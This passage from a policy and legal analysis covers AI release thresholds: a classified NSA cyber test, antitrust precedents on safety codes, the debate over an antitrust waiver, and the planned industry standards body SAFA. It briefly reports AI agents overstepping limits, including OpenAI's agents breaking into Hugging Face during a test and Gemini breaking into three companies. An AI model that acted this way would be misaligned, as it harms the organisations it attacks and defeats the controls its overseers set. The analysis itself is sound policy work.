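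In the Fable 5 case, the center's researchers tested whether the safeguards held, which is different from measuring what a model can do without them. A release decision needs both tests.

The executive order doesn't mention the center. The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department on designing the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult the department about the threshold. The government has therefore given the central decision to an intelligence agency, although the government's most experienced civilian testers work elsewhere. The NSA's knowledge of real attackers is a good reason to involve it, but its work is harder for outsiders to examine. Representative Lori Trahan has argued for civilian-led oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

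The department hired and fired a director for the center within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could affect the center's findings, though others think the closer connection might bring more money.

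The center changed its name this autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In October it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government guidance of its kind.

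The agencies depend on developers at nearly every stage. A developer decides whether and when to submit a model, and which version. Anthropic has also promised the government a large allocation of computing power for its tests and technical staff to work alongside its evaluators. Good elicitation is expensive, so this help could make the tests much better, and an agency with a $10 million budget would find it hard to refuse. But it also gives the company under review some influence over how thoroughly the government can test its models.

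The same dependence shows in the government's response to new mathematical discoveries by AI models. On 2 December the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA announced that recent findings affect the security of some current encryption, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The developers had disclosed the findings, and the agencies assessed them with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA is one of the few agencies with the expertise to check such a claim, but the government still needed the developers to tell it what the models had found.

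### What secrecy does to the threshold

Classifying the threshold makes it harder for a developer to write it in its own favor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comment on the framework, but no public account suggests that they chose the benchmark or the passing score. Secrecy also prevents a developer from training a model to score just below the threshold on a known test. Publishing a list of dangerous hacking tasks might also help attackers decide what to attempt.

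A developer can still learn where the threshold is by submitting models. Suppose a company's own test roughly tracks the government's secret one. The company submits models that score 40, 60 and 80 on its own test, and the government rules that only the last is covered. The company then knows the threshold lies between 60 and 80 on its own scale, and a fourth model could narrow the range. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company that releases several models a year will learn much more this way than a newcomer with one.

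The newcomer also has to ask the government whether the threshold applies to it. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with strong cyber abilities to expect this. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers who take part may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. If the threshold were published, a small developer could find out whether it applied by running its own test.

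Secrecy is most damaging when the government makes a mistake. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic could dispute the danger only because it eventually learned which technique had raised the concern and could test it on other models. A developer that disagreed with a classified score would have no published method to criticize and no right under the order to challenge the result. Outside researchers couldn't check the benchmark for bias between companies.

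That matters because officials may have their own motives. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. The order gives the government a role in choosing trusted partners but sets no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that the administration could use this discretion against companies it is in conflict with. No public evidence shows that politics caused the Fable 5 directive. But an unexplained directive against a company already in a legal fight with the government will raise that suspicion, and outsiders can't check it against a secret threshold.

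The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish the type of ability tested, the token budget, the number of attempts and the threshold score. An independent panel with security clearance could check that the agencies had applied these criteria consistently. Publishing them would make it somewhat easier for developers to aim just below the threshold, but that drawback seems acceptable if it lets everyone know that the same threshold applies to all developers.

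Neither change would widen the threshold beyond cyberattacks. It would not cover a model that helped a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, or one that could automate AI research. The order fills the gap that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves on cyberattacks, but the developers' own frameworks remain more demanding on biology.

The 30-day review also does not cover incidents that happen before a release triggers it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any such release. The framework that the White House finished a few weeks later had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The October practices cover incidents in training and testing, but they are voluntary too.

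## How competitors misused safety codes: the Hydrolevel and Allied Tube cases

A private safety code can determine which products sell even when no law requires anyone to follow it. The US Supreme Court has ruled on two cases in which companies used such a code against a rival's new product. Each code dealt with a real danger, and inspectors, insurers and governments had good reasons to rely on it.

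### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that publishes more than 400 codes and standards. Its boiler code is advisory, but 46 states had adopted it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). Because a boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, the code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass.

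McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that sank as the water fell. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a device that used a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so its surface can dip below a probe for a moment while the overall level is still safe, and so Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before it cut off the fuel. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

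An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The company used his position as follows:

1. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. Hardin was an executive at a boiler insurance company whose controlling owner, ITT, bought M&M within the year.
2. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another M&M vice president sent it.
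3. An ASME employee forwarded the letter to Hardin. As chairman, he could answer it without consulting the subcommittee if he treated his reply as "unofficial".
4. Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The employee signed this reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.
5. M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed to meet the code.

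Hardin's reasoning was wrong. If the water could fall two centimeters during the delay, an installer could place the probe two centimeters higher. The code required a result, but Hardin used it in his letter to object to one company's design.

The same thing could happen to a release threshold. Suppose a committee interprets a common rule that requires developers to stop misuse before it causes harm. A member who works for one developer could declare that a rival's filter gives no positive assurance because it checks conversations every few seconds instead of continuously. The rival could then no longer meet the threshold, even though its text had not changed.

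Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME's boiler committee conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning about them suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers remained reluctant to buy the probe. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, another ASME committee investigated and decided that all the society's officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question. The public learned this in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee.

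Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. The evidence included a 1973 internal M&M recommendation to keep James on, which praised his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products." It called this a planned strategy that had helped M&M win more than 70% of the market.

### Why the engineers' society had to pay

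M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. US antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages, so the judgment came to about $7.5 million. An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the award excessive and sent it back to the trial court.

The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability, six to three. Justice Blackmun, writing for five members of the Court, held that a standards body is liable when its agents break antitrust law with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders have reason to think they speak for it. The body is liable even if it did not approve the conduct or gain from it. He reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that if it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to know as little as possible about what they did.

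Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result on the narrower grounds that ASME had never disowned its members' conduct and that the jury had found ASME ratified or adopted it.

Justice Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed ASME, a nonprofit, to a far larger bill than the companies that benefited from it. He warned that standards bodies might stop answering questions to protect themselves, which would make the public less safe.

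ASME began publishing all written technical questions about its codes along with its answers, and this review led it to correct a few of them. A rival who reads a published answer can object at once, whereas Hydrolevel learned of Hardin's letter from a customer it had lost. Blackmun cited the new procedure to show that ASME could prevent such abuse. He also noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation of the code reasonably supported by safety concerns, so the decision does not make every unwelcome safety judgment an antitrust violation.

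### A packed meeting

Hardin and James relied on secrecy, but the steel companies in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) used a public vote.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments routinely adopt as law. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories also follow it. The code allowed builders to run electrical wiring through steel tubes called conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the association to allow it in the code too. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority vote of the members at the 1980 annual meeting.

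Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to pack the meeting. They signed up new members whose only function was to vote against plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and the association's board rejected an appeal.

Indian Head sued, and the jury found Allied Tube liable. It set damages at $3.8 million before tripling, for sales Indian Head lost because of the code's own influence on the market. The trial judge set the verdict aside under the *Noerr* doctrine, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they lobby the government for a rule, even one that hurts their competitors. An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed, seven to two.

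Justice Brennan's majority opinion rejected the comparison with lobbying. The association had no official authority, and its members included companies with economic reasons to restrain competition. Although legislatures copied its code, that did not make the association a legislature.

Allied Tube had complied with the association's rules, but Brennan did not accept this as a defense. A private standard can help competition only if the body that writes it has safeguards against bias from members "with economic interests in restraining competition". An association can't make its members' conduct lawful by adopting rules that lack such safeguards. Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He feared that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage frank discussion of product safety in such associations.

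The two cases call for different safeguards. Publishing its answers helped ASME, but it would not have stopped the steel companies, which voted openly. Their plan was possible because anyone could join and vote. The account of Hydrolevel in the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) emphasizes a balance of interests on committees and full disclosure of members' personal interests. Balance would have limited the steel companies' votes, and disclosure might have exposed James. A body that writes release thresholds would need both, and would also have to prevent a developer's employee from interpreting the threshold for a rival's model.

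### When a common threshold is an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning without proof of actual harm to the market. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Courts usually apply this more lenient test to restraints that support a genuine joint project, as Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains.

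The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court applied the per se rule, even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to make the agreement legal. The firm says a promise to "collectively slow capability development" looks very different from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

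Sharing technical warnings carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing weaknesses in AI models, but says it probably doesn't settle anything about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. No court appears to have ruled on a common release threshold, so the table is an estimate based on these general rules.

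| What the developers agree to do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a new way around safeguards | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and product plans |
| Use the same test, with each free to act on the result as it likes | Fairly low, under the rule of reason |
| Add the same safeguards once a model crosses a common threshold | Higher, especially if the threshold shuts out a rival that had no say in it |
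| Delay or withhold every model above a common threshold | Highest, because a court may call it a limit on output |

Developers who agree on a release threshold may struggle to defend it in court by arguing that competition makes them careless. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument in a 1978 case, when it defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers could more easily defend a threshold with evidence that models above it are dangerous.

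Antitrust law is also a better check on slanted thresholds than on lax ones. If a slanted threshold blocks a rival's model, the rival can show lost sales and sue for triple damages. Competitors don't lose sales because of a lax threshold, so they have little to sue over, though people harmed by an unsafe model might have other legal claims.

### A partial shield and missing guidelines

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, rather than triple that amount. A shared laboratory for testing safeguards could qualify, but a promise by each developer to slow its own separate research probably would not, since that is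 not a joint venture in any ordinary sense.

In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards organizations whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. These conditions resemble the safeguards Brennan had found missing. The extension could help a body like ASME, but it does not protect the companies that take part, so a company in Allied Tube's position would still face triple damages.

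In 2000 the two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally not challenge. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson later said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into a replacement, and the public comment period ended in May.

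The agencies were still working on the revision on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement appears to have come out by December. In September, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the Justice Department was also considering updating the 2014 statement on cyber threats to cover AI, but no updated version seems to exist.

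New guidelines would reduce the risk by clarifying when the federal agencies intend to act, but state officials and private plaintiffs could still sue. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson responded a few days later at Georgetown University. He said that companies asking for both an antitrust exemption and a host of regulations were seeking barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He said the combination sounded like "moat-digging" and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Ferguson called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic,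 according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

In August, Ferguson had called rivalry among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models arriving almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more concerned about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. An agreement to slow releases would restrict the competition he considered healthy.

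His suspicion of the combined requests is consistent with antitrust law. *Noerr* already protects developers from antitrust liability when they lobby for a statute that raises their rivals' costs, but they can be sued for a private agreement that has the same effect. A broad exemption would remove that risk and might leave a company that lost business to a slanted threshold with no antitrust claim.

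The newsletter AI Central makes a similar criticism of the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to the accord, its measures may later make sense as law. AI Central argues that the signatories already have most of the required internal structures, so they would be writing rules that they meet and smaller developers do not. This mechanism is plausible, but the accord is one page long, has no deadlines or penalties, and has not yet excluded anyone.

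A commercial motive does not by itself make a threshold bad, and Ferguson gave no example of a proposed threshold that would block a particular rival.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. He compared this with the airline industry, where competitors also help one another with safety. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, said he would meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

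Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Sharing a list of dangerous flaws probably needs no waiver. But Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to development, and he suggests that the government mediate this coordination or waive the antitrust rules for it. He calls the waiver narrow, but an agreement on when companies may train or release models would affect the most important part of their competition.

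Two former antitrust enforcers oppose a waiver. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing law can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their own products safe, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is less hostile to the companies but also thinks current law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

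### Proposals for a safe harbor

A safe harbor would protect a defined kind of agreement without exempting the whole industry. An analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare* proposed that Congress create safe harbors for cooperation on AI safety. The research center ICLE suggested that the agencies' new guidelines protect research collaborations with a market share below 25%. That could help small developers work together, but an agreement between the largest developers would very probably exceed the limit if the agencies added up the participants' shares.

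In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought officials should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, because they lack the expertise and could later use the same reasoning for other political goals. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, because companies might gradually erode competition without defined limits.

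Several of the experts favored business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. These letters seem the best available option for a common threshold. The developers would have to submit an actual text, and officials could ask which current and unreleased models it would stop, who would interpret it and whether smaller developers could object. A letter would not prevent private suits, and antitrust lawyers would need technical help to judge whether the threshold made sense. But the department could approve one agreement without also approving the same companies' next one.

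## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organization that could set common standards for frontier models without waiting for the government. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. A federal agency supervises FINRA, but according to the latest reports, no agency would supervise SAFA.

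### From an essay to a working group

The idea came from the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026, called for a US standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. It would work in stages:

1. The body chooses benchmarks and sets a threshold on them. Models that reach it count as "Frontier-class", and all others are exempt.
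2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the frontier developers.

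The plan therefore contains two thresholds, one for whether the body tests a model and another for whether the developer may release it. Hassabis says the tests should cover risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, but he doesn't say what result would count as a pass.

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, other developers and European officials before publishing the essay, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that the suspension of Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call", and he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

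The proposal won unusually broad support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. But these supporters may want different things. Hassabis presents voluntary testing as a first step toward a legal requirement, whereas Sacks seems to like the plan because it would limit government involvement.

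Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with an earlier proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. From its first day, the agency could block a model's release. Anthropic has since joined the work on a body that would have much less power.

For a time the government seemed likely to take part. Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead on their own.

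Two sources explain the stalled order slightly differently, and both could be right. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. The companies had asked for a supervisor and didn't get one, so they did not set out to avoid supervision.

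### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Little else is official. The body's name, SAFA, its timetable, its tasks and the absence of government oversight come from The Information's anonymous sources. Stan, writing in The Next Web, notes that the publication had not verified The Information's report.

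SAFA appears not to have launched yet, although at least one news aggregator has said it has. The Information's sources hoped for a launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders were still calling for developers to agree on common safety standards. OpenAI also said that day that it did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards, which it would presumably have known if SAFA had been running with Google and Anthropic as members. By December nobody seems to have published SAFA's rulebook, its list of members or the name of its chief executive.

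The working group has discussed candidates for the top posts. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing center. Some of these people had not yet been approached, and others may no longer be under consideration.

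Barnes and Christiano know enough to challenge a developer's test results, which few outsiders do. But Christiano could hardly judge OpenAI's models while he sat on the foundation's board, and Barnes would have to stay out of any decision about whether METR qualified as an auditor. Few people have both the expertise and no ties to the industry, and SAFA would need to find several.

### What the authority would do

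According to 李, the current plan gives SAFA five tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- decide which auditors and audit firms are qualified;
- set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation.

None of these tasks involves deciding which test result should stop a release. The third comes closest, because the commitments include the developers' own frontier safety frameworks. SAFA could use it to replace words such as "meaningful" in those frameworks with numbers, or only to ask each company to explain how it follows its own framework.

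GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Under the reported plan, SAFA might require an outside test of such a model with a fixed token budget, and a qualified auditor might confirm the result. This would be an improvement, since everyone could see how Google's and Anthropic's models did on the same test. But OpenAI would still decide whether to release its model by applying its own threshold, as it does now.

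Rules for reporting incidents are probably the most useful thing SAFA could produce quickly. Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google reported it on 18 September. Under a common 30-day deadline, other developers would have learned of the problem by the end of June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A deadline is also hard to slant toward one developer, because every developer has accidents and none can know who will have the next one.

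The choice of auditors is more sensitive. A developer that cannot influence the standard might still benefit if SAFA qualified only lenient firms. An auditor that depended on SAFA for its license to work and on SAFA's founders for most of its business would have two reasons not to be too strict.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The government's center already does some of this testing, but some members doubt that it has enough resources and want to add tests. The center's $10 million budget makes that doubt reasonable. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press, so the company has not simply tried to replace government testing with its own.

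If SAFA only writes standards, the quality of the results will depend on whoever runs the tests. If SAFA runs the tests itself, it will need a great deal of computing power, which its members would probably have to pay for or supply. Hassabis expected the companies to help design the tests at first. He wanted the body to build its own tests later and keep them secret, so that developers could not prepare their models for them. Until then, the founders would know the tests in advance, while a newcomer might not.

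### Which developers it would cover

李 reports that SAFA would probably not evaluate Meta or most developers of open-weight models in its first round. SAFA could include these developers later if their models reached its threshold, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not decided who can join or what members would have to do.

If SAFA leaves out open-weight developers, it will miss models that nobody can recall after release. Covering them without giving them a vote would mean that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write a threshold for their competitors. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

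Aidan Gomez of Cohere accuses the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. Cohere sells models too, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but his question about who gets to write the rules is still fair. Hassabis had proposed a board with open-source representatives and, as he told Axios, a majority of independent members. Public accounts of SAFA do not say whether the companies have kept either idea.

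The threshold for coverage could also rise as models improve. Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated regularly, perhaps every quarter, to keep up with what models can do. Suppose the body tests every model that reaches 90% of the best current score. In January the best model scores 60, so the threshold is 54. By December the best model scores 90, so the threshold is 81. A new model that scores 70 in December is exempt, although it is more capable than January's best model.

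Hassabis does not propose this formula, and he may intend something stricter. But a threshold that identifies the leading models won't necessarily identify the dangerous ones. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models could have today's hacking abilities as well as far graver biological and nuclear ones. Most of those models would be somewhat behind the frontier. To catch them, the body would need a second threshold, based on danger, that did not rise when the best models improved.

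Within days of the essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that, in Kahn's account, almost equals the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A voluntary US body could not make Moonshot submit anything. Kahn suggests that a compulsory test for the US market would cover foreign companies that wanted American customers, and that other countries might come to rely on it, as many rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's drug decisions. He adds that it would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own use.

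### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. The table compares it with Hassabis's proposal and with what The Information's sources have said about SAFA.

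| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it of nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first; later a test that frontier models must pass for US release | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC, which must approve most changes to the rules | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None |
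| Board | More public members than industry members | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from the industry | Not reported |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once the test is compulsory | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | Not reported |

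FINRA's power comes mainly from the first row, because a brokerage firm that it expels generally cannot go on dealing with the public. A developer that SAFA expelled would lose SAFA's recognition and no longer have to follow its rules. Expulsion would hurt the developer only if large customers, insurers or the government refused to deal with nonmembers. Hassabis hopes that developers will value being a recognized "Frontier Lab". That might persuade them to join, but it would be a weak reason to hold back a finished product.

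The second row matters most if a threshold favors the developers who wrote it. If FINRA's largest members drafted a rule that hurt small brokers, the small brokers could object to the SEC before the rule took effect. A small AI developer's only recourse outside SAFA would be to bring an antitrust case.

Even the White House could not have copied FINRA by executive order alone. Congress authorized the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them in financial markets. Kahn's claim that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to do this is slightly too strong, since the other commission supervises a similar body for the futures industry. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to make AI developers join a body and obey its rules.

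Having few members would also make it harder for SAFA to expel one. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, and although the largest pay far more than the rest, it can expel almost any of them without endangering its budget. If SAFA had three members paying equal shares, it would lose a third of its income by expelling one, and the other two would be judging their closest competitor.

### How well FINRA works

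Kahn reports several criticisms of FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerage firms that fund it instead of small investors. Whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at large firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars occasionally than to follow the rules.

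Bennett's criticism is the most relevant to release thresholds. In the earlier example, an eight-week delay cost a developer $400 million. If SAFA detected half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $800 million for a developer that cared only about money to choose to wait. No voluntary member is likely to agree to a fine that large, so SAFA would have to rely on other deterrents, such as publishing the violation or persuading cloud companies not to offer the model.

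FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" but gave the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, used public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to previously expelled firms to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

This evidence is one-sided. SLCG's clients litigate over securities, one year is a short time to judge a new power, and Warren and Bennett describe what FINRA fails to do. None of it shows whether the SEC would have done better with the same firms and money. It does support a more limited worry that a self-regulatory organization can be too lenient with its members even when it has compulsory membership, public board members and a federal supervisor. As far as anyone has reported, SAFA would start without any of these.

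SLCG could criticize FINRA only because the records were public. Outsiders could criticize SAFA in the same way if developers had to publish their incidents and test results. If developers reported only to SAFA, nobody else could tell whether it had overlooked the AI equivalent of those 13 firms. Cheated investors also tend to notice their losses and complain, but nobody may complain about a model that slightly raises the risk of a biological attack until an attack happens.

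The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but he wants a clear, precise plan for making them mandatory and independent audits of whether companies comply. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable", and Stan reports that Bill Gates considers it insufficient for AI. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will allow.

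His argument is hard to dismiss, because without SAFA developers would keep applying their own incompatible frameworks. But SAFA could do harm if Congress decided that its existence made a law unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to be using it to argue against legislation for now. Grande (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, that the leaders of both companies had renewed their calls for tighter guardrails.

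### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already cooperates on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023 to develop and share good safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum cannot compel its members to do anything.

The Forum's history suggests that meetings and shared research alone do not produce a common release threshold. Three years after it began, Anthropic's main policy still had no cyber threshold, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had different ones. But the founders never asked the Forum to make members adopt the same limit, so it has not failed at what SAFA might attempt. According to 李, the companies want SAFA to have more power to carry out its decisions and perhaps a direct role in testing.

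A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that a new body might not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create organizations in response to public concern. If SAFA publishes a result that embarrasses one of its founders, that will be one sign that it is more than a response to public concern.

The move from the Forum to SAFA also affects Meta, which belongs to the Forum but is not one of SAFA's founders. Zuckerberg's opposition to the White House draft suggests that Meta may not want to join. If it stays out, SAFA's founders will agree more easily, but they will lose the chance to hear from a large competitor before they finish the text.

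### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with some of the same matters. The signatories included Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the draft order. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft is therefore outside the accord, although it helped found the Forum and was an early supporter of Hassabis's idea.

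The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
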